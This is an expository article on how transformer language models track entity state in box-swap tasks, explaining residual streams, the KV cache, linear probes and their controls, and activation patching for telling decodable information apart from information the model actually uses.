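# Entity state at intermediate tokens: what can be decoded and what the model uses

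## Entity state, token positions and the two questions about them

Entity tracking is the task of following what is true of people, objects or variables as a text describes changes to them. A cook does this when reading a recipe step that puts the eggs in the bowl, and a programmer does it when reading a line such as `a = b + 1`, which gives `a` a new value. Large language models also track entities, though how well they do it varies by model and text. The *entity state* is what is true of an entity at a given point in the text, such as which object a box holds or what value a variable has.

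There are two questions about how a model does this. After it processes a sentence that changes something, do its activations (the numbers it computes at that point in the text) contain the new state? And when it later answers a question about the entity, does it take the answer from those activations? The activations can contain the new state without the model using them to answer, because of how a language model moves information around.

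### How information gets from one token to another

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector of several thousand numbers, called the *residual stream*. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer of the model then adds its output to it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The vector after the last layer determines the prediction of the next token.

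Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write this compactly. With r(i, ℓ) for the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, and h for the layer's computation,

r(i, ℓ) = h( r(1, ℓ−1), …, r(i, ℓ−1) ).

At position i, each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's outputs at position i and earlier positions.

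Inside a layer, a step called attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward block then computes on the result. Attention works by matching. Position t produces a query vector q(t), and each position s up to and including t produces a key k(s) and a value v(s). The weight of s in what t receives is

A(t, s) = softmax( q(t)·k(s) / √d ),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position t then receives the weighted sum of the values. The key therefore governs how much a position contributes, and the value is what it contributes. Every layer has many attention heads that do this side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values.

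The keys and values at a position never depend on later text, so the model can compute them once and store them in the *KV cache*. Information passes between positions only through this cache. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) conclude that any information a later computation uses about an update must either be in the cache entries the model wrote while reading the update or be computed afresh when the question arrives.

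Under the same structure, later tokens cannot revise a value's representation at the place where the text mentioned it, as Dokme and Heck (2026) point out in *Lost with a Map*, so the old state stays in the cache after an update. If the new state first appears at some token after layer 20, later positions can read it only from layer 21 onwards. Later positions cannot read what the last layer adds at a token, because no further layer remains to make keys and values from it. A classifier could recover an entity's state from that final vector with perfect accuracy, but that information could not affect a later answer unless it was also present at a lower layer.

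### The box task and a running example

The usual test material comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Kim and Schuster designed it after re-examining a result from Li and colleagues (2021), who had trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, to recover the contents of seven beakers after instructions to pour, mix or drain. The probe was right for about 75% of the beakers, but this result looked better than it was. Each instruction touches at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states in the test were the initial ones. Many of the rest were empty beakers, which can be predicted from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. On the 12.4% of cases in neither group, the probe got 3.1% right.

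Kim and Schuster's own worlds have seven boxes, each with room for three objects from a list of 100 everyday nouns. A description gives the initial contents, and then twelve random operations each put an object into a box, remove one or move one between boxes. Before the first operation and after each one, the model has to complete "Box N contains" for every box, which makes 91 questions per scenario. No operation empties a box outright, so the model can't get the answer from a single phrase. Kim and Schuster also report accuracy separately for boxes whose contents have changed, where repeating the initial description gives the wrong answer. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated it. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 still named the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box.

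Those scores are now out of date. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports far better tracking when the test is a naturalistic story, and argues that moving things between numbered boxes is a poor model of ordinary reading. The artificial setup still helps research on mechanisms, because the experimenter knows the true state at every token.

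The running example is a small variant from *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026). Its correct answer is "sock".

| Text | Role of its tokens | State that the text so far determines |
|---|---|---|
| Box R contains the rabbit. Box S contains the sock. Box T contains the toy. | Mention tokens: the box letters and the three objects | The initial state, one box at a time |
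| Swap the items of Box S and Box R. | Update tokens | The new state, from the final "R" onwards |
| Which item does Box R contain? | Question | The new state, and from "R" onwards which part of it matters |
| Answer: | Readout position: the colon | The same |

The right-hand column narrows down which tokens could hold the state after the swap. At "Box S and" in the swap sentence, the text has not yet named the other box, so the first tokens that could hold the new state are the "R" that ends the sentence and the full stop after it. Anything a probe recovers at "sock" in the description concerns the arrangement before the swap.

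### Three claims about one finding

Suppose a researcher reports that the activations at that full stop contain "Box R: sock". The report could mean three things of increasing strength.

It could mean that the state is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict what Box R holds from the activations at this position and layer, on texts outside its training set. Decodability is a correlation between the activations and the box's contents, and it doesn't depend on how the rest of the model uses those activations.

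It could mean that the state is *causally used* for the answer. Then changing the information at that position and layer from "sock" to "cup" should make the model answer "cup". Experimenters usually make the change by patching, which means copying in activations from a run on a different text. The answer has to change to "cup" specifically, because an edit that merely damages the activation can also make the answer wrong.

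It could also mean that later steps treat the information as a state and compute from it. To test this, we can add a second operation before the question that swaps the items of Boxes R and T, then ask about Box T. If the model uses the state at the first full stop as the input to the second swap, editing "sock" to "cup" in that state should make the answer for Box T "cup".

Ordinary attention can leave decodable information unused. The attention heads at the colon may put all their weight on the original mention of the sock and none on the full stop, in which case the copy at the full stop has no effect. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes a comparable case in Qwen3-32B, where the tokens that describe one character also carry the previous character's trait, but the model does not use that copy when it has to say who has the trait.

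A model could also use information stored at an intermediate token even if that information doesn't represent an entity's state. It might prepare an answer to the most likely question at the full stop and copy it at the colon, but handle a second swap by going back to the original sentences. An edit at the full stop would then change the answer about Box R but not the answer about Box T. Something similar happens with removals. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models handle an instruction to remove an object by tagging the object, which makes it a less probable answer whichever box is asked about. This gives the right result for the box the object was removed from. But because the tag isn't tied to a particular box, it doesn't record what any box contains, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that this leads to failures.

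### Why a token can carry information that no later step reads

Rofin and colleagues explain why a language model trained only to predict the next token can still keep information that plays no part in the answer. They show that, for any position and layer, the gradient (the signal that adjusts the model's weights during training) splits exactly into three parts. The first comes from the prediction of the very next token and passes through the vector at that position. They call its effect *direct learning*. The second comes from later predictions, which reach the vector through attention, and is called *pre-caching*. The third never passes through that vector but still changes how the model computes it, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. They call this *circuit sharing*.

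Direct learning is the most obvious source of information that isn't needed for a later question. In the swap sentence, after "Box S and Box", a list of the other boxes helps the model predict the next token, which is probably one of their letters. This is enough reason for the activations to contain the list, whatever the later question is.

Pre-caching produces unused values because the model computes them before the later tokens that determine whether they are needed. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) isolates this effect with a task whose input is a series of random numbers x. At each step the target is usually x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding inputs. The sine of the current input is therefore useless for the current output, but linear probes could decode it at the current position after the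 first of the model's two layers. With p at 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten targets includes a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, so about 90% of these values are decodable but never needed. When Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient from later positions, the loss at this setting rose from 0.096 to 1.10, close to the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

How much of this happens in ordinary language is less clear. Wu and colleagues saw little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. They explain the small models' results by "breadcrumbs", features that serve the present prediction and happen to be useful later. Rofin and colleagues, who trained tiny models on children's stories, found that blocking the same gradient raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the dispute matters little for entity state, since on either view a token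 can hold information for questions that never appear in the text. If a model prepared the contents of R, S and T at the swap, two of the three would go unused when the question was only about R. The information may also serve another type of question. Bogdan and Lindsey's model does not use the copied trait for recall, but the trait does help it to say which character came after which.

Circuit sharing can put information at a token where it serves no purpose. A circuit that looks up a box's contents at the readout position may also run at the words "Box R" in the swap sentence, because the model uses the same weights at every token. Rofin and colleagues measured this effect in a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of squares that have no bearing on which moves are legal next, though less well than the state of relevant squares. The direct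 part of the gradient made no measurable contribution to the features for the irrelevant squares (a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74, in the paper's units of influence), whereas pre-caching contributed between 0.55 and 3.05 and sharing between 2.93 and 9.91.

Attention also adds by-products. A head that reads a position receives the whole value vector, including parts the current computation doesn't need, and whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Wu and colleagues found such intermediate terms still present in the last vector of their synthetic model, where only the output step discarded them.

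Some unused information is a duplicate. If attention copies "sock" to the swap sentence, the cache holds the word's content twice, and the model can answer from the original. But if the model reads both copies, deleting one may not change the answer, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the deleted copy was unused.

### Two accounts of the swap

Oh and Demberg set out two possibilities for when the model determines that Box R holds the sock. Both use Feng and Steinhardt's idea of a *binding ID*, an internal label that an entity shares with its attribute. In the example, R and the rabbit have label 0, S and the sock have label 1, and T and the toy have label 2.

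On the first account, a *global state update*, the model re-encodes the whole situation as soon as it processes the swap. Its activations at that point represent R with the sock, S with the rabbit and T with the toy, and the model answers by reading off the entry for the box in the question.

On the second, *retrieval conditioned rebinding*, the original labels stay as they are and the swap supplies a rule for redirecting them. For a swap of the boxes with labels i and j the rule is

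ρ(k) = j if k = i; ρ(k) = i if k = j; ρ(k) = k otherwise.

A question about Box R starts from label 0. The rule turns 0 into 1, and the model retrieves the object with label 1 from the word "sock" in the second sentence of the description. The swap sentence only has to provide an *address*, information about where to find the object. The *payload*, the object itself, stays at its first mention in the text.

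If the model stores the new arrangement at the swap, copying activations from the full stop into another run should transfer that arrangement for all three boxes, whichever one the question names. If the model works it out later, the strongest effects should come from copying activations at the readout position and at the original mention of the sock. Tang and colleagues consider the same two possibilities for longer sequences of operations. Either a fixed-size vector encodes the contents of every box before the query, or the model gathers the information about one box once the query has named it.

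Because the whole text remains in the cache, a model can defer working out the state until the question, without keeping a running record. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why pretrained models differ from the toy models that other researchers have trained to track state step by step, since in the box task the objects' names appear in the text and the operations repeat them. But the model must then do all the work at the question's few tokens, in a fixed number of layers.

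Storing the state at each update seems to avoid that limit only in part. Attention reads only from the layer below, so a record of the second swap that builds on the record of the first must sit at least one layer higher. Ten swaps, each updating the last record, would need at least ten layers. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it cannot keep updating the record this way for as long as the text goes on.

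The accounts are also more compatible than their names suggest. Oh and Demberg ask what the model relies on when it answers. Wu and Shomali ask both that and what the model writes to its cache while reading the swap. A model could write "R: sock" to the cache at that point and still find its answer by redirecting a label to the second sentence.

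## What probes find at mention and update tokens

Researchers have usually used probes to find out what a model's activations contain at each token before asking how the model reaches its answer. The results depend a good deal on how they train and score the probe.

### The linear probe and its controls

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model over many texts with known entity states, saves the vector h at one token position and one layer, and pairs each vector with a label, such as the object that Box R holds at that point. The model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe then computes

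p(y | h) = softmax(A h + b),

where A has one row of weights for each possible label and b has one number for each. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Each row of A is a direction in the space of activations, and the score for "sock" rises as h moves along the row for "sock". A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of A h + b.

Because h has several thousand entries, a probe can fit its training texts by memorising them, so only its accuracy on held-out texts counts. Those texts also have to differ from the training texts in more than their object names, as Kim and Schuster ensured for the initial descriptions in their experiments with boxes. The held-out accuracy should be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. Guessing evenly among three objects is right a third of the time, but if Box R holds the sock in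 60% of the texts, a probe that always answers "sock" scores 60%.

A high held-out score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. To address this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging with activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise.

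Selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The caution about low values seems right. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random word labels, which gave it a selectivity of only 19.80 points relative to its score on real parts of speech, yet the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was the least able to learn the task by itself. It probably scored well on the random labels because activations encode which word they belong to, and the labels depend only on the word.

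Random labels for words are also a poor control for entity state, because the state after a swap doesn't depend on the word being probed. Position in the text is a more likely shortcut, since most boxes still hold their original contents early in a text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because its probes predict whether a patch will succeed and patches at early positions succeed more often. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves whatever position can predict but removes any other link between activations and labels.

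*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses an equivalent control for models that track state, exchanging whole sequences of labels between texts. One of its tasks is to follow permutations of three items, which is the same as tracking repeated swaps among Boxes R, S and T. The control probes' average accuracy was between 17.5% and 17.9%, close to the 17.7% achievable from position alone. The probe trained on the true labels reached 93.8% in a transformer.

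### How "not present" labels inflate accuracy

A further problem with the box task is that each text mentions only a few of the 100 possible objects. Suppose, as an invented example, that a text mentions ten objects and Box R holds two of them. A researcher trains 100 yes/no probes, one per object, to predict whether that object is in Box R. *Recall* is the share of the objects in the box that the probes identify, and *precision* is the share of the objects they identify that are in the box.

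| Objects the probes call "present" | Accuracy over all 100 objects | Accuracy over the 10 mentioned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 80% | 0% | undefined |
| One of the two in Box R, and one from another box | 98% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| All ten that the text mentions | 92% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Exactly the two in Box R | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Probes that have learned nothing reach 98% accuracy, the same as probes that find half of the contents. Leaving out the 90 objects that the text never mentions lowers both accuracies to 80%, so only recall and precision distinguish the two kinds of probe.

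### Mention tokens in BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran the beaker experiment whose 75% score Kim and Schuster later critically examined. Their models, BART and T5, have an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions and a decoder that then writes the output. The encoder's representations of the words "the second beaker has 2 red" can therefore contain information about what happens to that beaker several sentences later. In a model like Llama they can't, because information only flows forwards.

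Li and colleagues trained each model to predict the next instruction, then froze the encoder. To test a statement such as "the first beaker has 2 green", they encoded it with the same model, averaged the vectors over the words that first described the beaker, and fitted one linear map between that average and the encoded statement. The best-matching statement was the prediction. The 75% score is for single beakers, and the probe on T5 got all seven right in only 14.3% of cases. On a randomly initialised network, the same probe got 64.9% of single beakers right, barely more than the 62.7% from assuming that nothing changes.

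They then trained a separate probe for each word of the initial description to find which tokens carried the final state. The probe for the beaker's own colour word was the most accurate, followed by those for other words about that beaker. Probes for words about other beakers were barely more accurate than always predicting the most common final state (32.4%). Li and colleagues concluded that the state is stored, roughly, at mentions of the entity. Kim and Schuster's reanalysis suggests that the colour words did well because most beakers still had their initial contents, so a word like "red" usually still described them. The probe nearly always failed on cases that required real tracking, so the beaker results give very little evidence about where a *changed* state would be stored.

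In the other dataset, built from a text adventure game, the location of the probed token mattered much less. Decoding an entity's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen entity lowered T5's accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The last mention of an entity worked a little better than the first (97.6% against 95.9%). The idea that an entity's state is stored at its mentions therefore fits the beaker data better than the game data.

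The paper also includes an early test of whether the model uses the entity state it encodes. Li and colleagues wrote two texts with the same initial description, one ending with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with one that empties the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description in the first encoding with those from the second. If the vectors carry the final state, the combined encoding represents both beakers as empty, and the decoder should avoid instructions to drain, pour or mix either one.

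| Encoding given to the decoder | BART: instructions that fit both beakers being empty | T5: the same |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker emptied | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second beaker emptied | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The edit clearly changed what the models wrote, and in the predicted direction, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the probing experiments were meant to support. Every edited state was "empty", which can be inferred from a single drain instruction, so the decoder only needed some sign, at the words for the second beaker, that it had been drained. Li and colleagues also swapped whole vectors, not just the part their probe relied on. They note that the experiment leaves open whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in the stored state.

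### The readout position in CodeLlama and Llama

In a model that processes text only forwards, a changed state can first appear at the update tokens. Tang and colleagues looked for it in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, using a version of Kim and Schuster's box task. They placed their main probes at the readout position, the last word of "Box 1 contains the". At every layer, they trained three kinds of probe, with one of each kind for each of 100 objects. A *global* probe predicts which of the seven boxes holds its object, with an eighth label for "not present". A *local* probe predicts only whether the object is in the box named in the question. A *mention* probe predicts whether the text has mentioned the object.

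For objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama's global probes stayed below 0.3, where guessing evenly among eight labels would give about 0.12. The local probes came close to 0.9, and the mention probes also did well. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. So at the readout position, probes can decode which objects the text has named and something about what is in Box 1, but not where everything is.

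The 0.9 figure makes the local probes look better than they are. Tang and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 0.5, but with seven boxes, only about one in seven mentioned objects is in the box being asked about, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right roughly 86% of the time. The 63% recall and 57% precision they report for CodeLlama are better evidence. Naming every object in the text would give a precision of only about 14%, so the local probes must have found something specific to the box.

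It's less clear that the local probes found a state the model uses to work out its answer. The vector at "the" has to determine the next word, and in the last layers it must favour the object the model is about to name. The probes did best around those layers, so at least part of their success may come from decoding the answer itself.

The failure of the global probes rules out a complete map of the boxes only at the readout position. A model that had stored the state of all seven boxes at the last operation would not need to copy the whole list to the readout position, since it could look up the one box in the question. Whether a complete map exists earlier depends on what the operation phrases encode.

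### The operation phrases

Tang and colleagues tested those phrases in an appendix. They reworded the texts so that the object always comes before the box number, as in "Put the watch into Box 1", which allows the representation at the number token to include the whole operation. At that token, they trained probes to predict everything the box holds after the operation. If Box 1 already held the peach, the probes for "peach" and "watch" should predict yes and the other 98 should predict no. If the next operation is "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" and Box 0 held only the apple, all the probes should predict no at "0", and only those for "apple", "peach" and "watch" should predict yes at "1".

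| Token at which the probes read | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in the operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, "the" after the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy but quite different precision, for the reason shown in the invented example. Listing every object mentioned would achieve a precision of about 13% or 15% too, and the list would include every correct object. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model gathers the state of a box only after the question.

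They trained these probes only on the last layer, because probes at the readout position did best in the late layers. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence. At "the", the late layers help predict an object's name, but at the box number in an operation they help predict something like a full stop. Later tokens also can't attend to the last layer's output. A state could appear in the middle layers, enter the cache there, and fade from the vector before the last layer. Something like this may happen with removals, since Tang and colleagues could decode from a remove phrase that its object had been removed, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The last-layer probes don't test whether earlier layers encode the contents of a whole box.

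The models' low accuracy on the task is also a concern. The main probes ran on texts without worked examples, and in that format CodeLlama named the exact contents of non-empty boxes in 2.4% to 28.5% of cases, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26.4% to 56.3% of cases, and in 57.3% to 91.3% when given two worked examples. The scoring is strict, since one missing object counts as a failure, but with a single put operation CodeLlama's most probable next word was a correct object 91% of the time.

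Test format alone can matter a lot. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, instruction tuning raised accuracy by up to 52.4 points when models had to write out an answer, but didn't improve it when the test only compared the probabilities of two continuations. Even so, Llama may represent the boxes better in the format where it answers better.

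### Earlier states across layers

Even if a model doesn't apply the operations before the question, it could still replay them afterwards. At "the", it might work out the initial contents of Box 1 in the early layers, then apply the operations one by one in the layers above. Tang and colleagues tested this with probes for each state of the box. For a box that two operations had changed, they trained separate sets of probes on the initial contents, the contents after the first change, and the final contents. If the model replays the operations, the probes for the initial state should peak in the lowest layers, and those for the final state should peak last.

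Tang and colleagues saw no such order in either model, for any number of operations. The probes for earlier states were most accurate around the same layers as those for the final state, but their accuracy was lower. Overlap between the labels would produce this pattern. A box that holds the peach and then gains the watch has the peach in both states, so a probe that in effect reads the final contents will also get much of the earlier contents right. For this analysis, they counted only texts that the model had answered correctly, so poor performance can't explain the missing order. They conclude that the models process the operations in parallel.

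The structure of the task makes this plausible, because every operation names the object it affects, so the last operation to name an object settles where it is. A model can find the contents of Box 1 by checking each object's last mention, without tracking what the box held in between. But "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no object, and after several swaps a model has to combine them in sequence to locate an object. Similarly, in a variant Kim and Schuster used, an operation moves the contents of one box to another without listing them. The parallel strategy that Tang and colleagues found may not extend to such texts.

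### What a successful probe leaves open

Decoding information with a linear probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, though some researchers have thought otherwise. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes the view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the model doesn't use. The concern about complex probes is sound.

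*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) uses synthetic data to show that a probe can recover information a model doesn't need for its task. The models learned a task in which the probed property was random noise, and the probe still recovered it considerably above chance. Shrinking the representation lowered the probe's accuracy but left accuracy on the main task about the same, which suggests that models keep unneeded information when they have spare capacity.

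More recent work finds the same gap in transformers. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could recover how deeply nested a bracket was, but removing the directions the probes used barely changed the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and ranked them twice, by how much weight a probe gave them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly.

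A model can fail to use information even at the readout position. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on final-layer vectors from questions about a variable's value that the model had answered wrongly. The probe recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times chance. The model's output step also applies a linear map to that vector to choose a word, but it had chosen a different value.

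### What a failed probe leaves open

A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the state may be there in a form the probe can't use. Suppose that Box R starts with either the sock or the rabbit, and its contents may then be swapped with the other box's. At the full stop, one direction holds a = +1 for the sock and −1 for the rabbit as the starting content, and another holds s = +1 for no swap and −1 for a swap. The product a·s then gives the current content of Box R. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting weights for a linear probe are zero and it performs at chance, even though a and s together determine the answer.

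A nonlinear probe could multiply the two numbers, but then the probe would be carrying out the swap. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve their input. We couldn't tell from its success whether the model had worked out the new contents or had only kept the information needed to do so. This is a bigger problem for entity state than for parts of speech, because the test is meant to show whether the model has performed the update.

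A nonlinear probe is more informative when it fails along with the linear probe. *Refit the Probe* repeated one of its analyses with a one-hidden-layer probe, which scored 96.9% where the linear probe had scored 96.1%, and 52.5% where the linear probe had scored 56.0%. So in the models where both probes scored low, the linear probe hadn't missed a nonlinear code of the kind that a one-hidden-layer probe can learn.

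A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. Tang and colleagues used about 5,000 sentences for their local and global probes. A queried box holds one or two of the 100 objects, so each local probe had perhaps 50 to 100 positive examples to fit thousands of weights. That was enough for the local probes to succeed, but a fainter signal at the operation phrases might need more. Li and colleagues' design makes better use of the data because it fits a single linear map for all statements, so every example helps to train the same weights.

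No single token may have the whole state. If the rebinding account is right, the swap sentence holds only an address, and the objects stay at their first mentions. Attention at the colon can combine the two, but a probe on one vector can't. A single token can also hold properties of several entities in different directions, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for characters and their traits using a multi-slot probe. A probe that decodes only one property per token may miss the others. To cover these cases, a decoder needs access to the keys and values that the operation leaves in the cache at every layer, which later tokens can read.

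## How patching tests whether a token's state is read

A probe can't show that later tokens read the information it decodes, even if it has access to the whole cache. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) therefore use patching alongside their probes.

### Copying a vector from one run into another

A patching experiment needs two texts that differ in one fact. Suppose that Box S contains the sock in the recipient text and the cup in the donor text, and that the texts are otherwise identical. They must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other. The experimenter then does the following:

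1. Run the model on the donor text and save the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. Run it on the recipient text and check that it answers "sock".
3. Run the recipient text again, but at one position and one layer, replace the vector with the donor's vector from the same place. Let the rest of the computation run on as usual.
4. Record the answer, then repeat the patched run for every other position and layer.

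The running example has nearly 40 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the full grid takes about 1,200 patched runs for each pair of texts. Experimenters average the results over many pairs, and Oh and Demberg used 300.

A patch at position i after layer ℓ can change only what the model computes above layer ℓ, at position i and later positions. If we patch the full stop after the swap, the cache still holds "sock" at its original mention, which now conflicts with the cache entries at the full stop. If the model answers "cup", that word must have come through the full stop, because nothing else in the recipient's run contains it.

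### Scoring the answer

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the fraction of patched runs that give the predicted answer. The prediction comes from the hypothesis under test, so the same runs can score high for one hypothesis and low for another. Experimenters often keep only texts on which the model answers correctly without a patch, because its ordinary mistakes would otherwise lower the IIA too. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses this filter in its study of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct follows what characters in a story believe.

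IIA registers only a change in the top answer. The *logit difference* also registers smaller shifts. A logit is the score the model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and for the two objects in the example,

LD = logit(cup) − logit(sock).

Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it reproduced the donor's preference in full:

effect = (LD patched − LD recipient) / (LD donor − LD recipient).

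Suppose LD is −4 in the recipient run, +4 in the donor run and −1 after the patch. The patch raises LD by 3 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the effect is 3/8, or 0.375. The model still answers "sock", so this pair adds nothing to the IIA, even though the patch moved LD towards "cup".

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against measuring a patch's effect by the probability of an answer such as "cup" or "sock", because a probability can't fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the word they were scoring had a probability of only 0.03 before the patch, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. As a result, they missed an attention head that works against the right answer, which they did find when they used the logit difference. The same problem can affect tests of the removal tags that Tang and colleagues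 found, which make an object less likely as an answer. If the object is already improbable in the recipient run, copying in a tag will hardly change its probability.

The logit difference can also miss changes, because it compares only two words. A patch that makes the model answer "toy" could leave the difference between "cup" and "sock" unchanged. Some researchers therefore also compare the full output distributions using KL divergence, which measures the size of a change but doesn't show which answer became more likely.

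### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Many researchers call one run "clean" and the other "corrupted". They either copy clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer, or copy corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones break it. In the sock and cup example, the labels are arbitrary because the model answers correctly in both runs. The direction of copying matters more when the corrupted run has lost the information altogether, for instance because the experimenter added random noise to the word "sock".

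Suppose the model keeps two copies of the new state, one at the final "R" of the swap sentence and one at the full stop, and either is enough. Restoring one copy brings back "sock", but damaging one copy doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. Suppose instead that the model needs both an address from the full stop and an object from its first mention. Damaging either breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Restoring tests whether a vector is sufficient, given everything else in the corrupted run, while damaging tests whether the model needs it. Zhang and Nanda base their recommendations on restoring alone and leave a comparison of the two methods to later work.

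### Copying less than the whole vector

A whole-vector patch changes everything that later layers compute from that position, including the keys and values that every attention head reads. This makes the patch a good test of whether the position matters, but it gives little information about how it matters.

Patching only the keys or only the values is more informative. If copying the donor's values at the full stop produces "cup", the full stop supplies content to later positions. If only the donor's keys have an effect, the full stop affects where later positions attend.

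Patching can also copy the attention weights themselves. Oh and Demberg took the weights of chosen heads at the colon from a donor run and applied them to the recipient's own values. Some donors, used as a control, had different objects in the same arrangement. Their weights point to the same place as the recipient's, so patching them in should not favor the donor's object. In other donors, the correct object was in a different place. Heads that select an address should then fetch whatever object the *recipient* has in that place.

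*Path patching* is narrower still, because it changes only what one attention head receives from one earlier head. Every other component receives the recipient's normal activations. Oh and Demberg changed either the input to a head's values, to test what content it takes from the earlier head, or the input to its query, to test whether the earlier head influences which tokens it attends to. Prakash and colleagues used a related method on whole vectors. They patched the tokens that name the characters and objects but froze the later copies that the model would normally derive from them, so the patch could affect the answer only through the route they wanted to test.

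Most studies start by patching whole vectors, because to use these narrower patches researchers need a good idea of which heads to examine, and a model can have a thousand heads. Researchers can also copy only one direction within a vector, but this can create misleading effects of its own.

### Patches that separate a stored value from a stored address

Four patches on the running example test whether the swap sentence stores the new arrangement (the global state update account) or only an address (the retrieval conditioned rebinding account). Without a patch, the recipient's answer is always "sock".

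| Patch | What differs in the donor text | Where to patch | Answer if the swap stores the new state | Answer if the swap stores only an address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention patch | Box S contains the cup | The object in Box S | "cup" in early layers, then "sock" | "cup" until the colon fetches the object |
| Value patch | Box S contains the cup | Full stop after the swap | "cup" | "sock" |
| Address patch | The swap is between Box T and Box R | Full stop after the swap | "toy" | "toy" |
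| Mixed patch | The swap is between Box T and Box R, and Box T contains the drum | Full stop after the swap | "drum" | "toy" |

In the lowest layers, patching the mention is equivalent to changing the word in the text, so the answer becomes "cup" on either account. In higher layers, the result depends on which account is right. If the tokens of the swap sentence have already copied the object, patching the original mention no longer changes the answer. If the colon reads the object directly from the mention, the patch still changes the answer until the layer where that happens.

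The value patch tests whether the full stop stores the object itself. Both texts have the same boxes and the same swap, so an address stored there would be the same in both runs, and copying it would not change the answer. The answer can change to "cup" only if the patch copies the object itself.

The address patch uses the same objects in both texts but changes which box takes part in the swap. An address copied from the donor would direct the model to Box T's object, which is the toy in the recipient text. A copied stored state would also change the answer to "toy", because Box R holds the toy in the donor text. A change to "toy" therefore shows only that the model uses some information about the swap from the full stop. If the value patch at the same position and in the same layers left the answer at "sock", the change suggests that this information is an address. If neither patch has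 an effect, the model may be reading the box letters in the swap sentence directly.

The mixed patch distinguishes the two accounts in a single experiment. Patching in a stored value would make the model answer "drum", the donor's answer, while patching in an address would make it answer "toy", the object at that address in the recipient. "Toy" is the answer to neither text, so it is hard to explain except as the donor's address applied to the recipient's objects.

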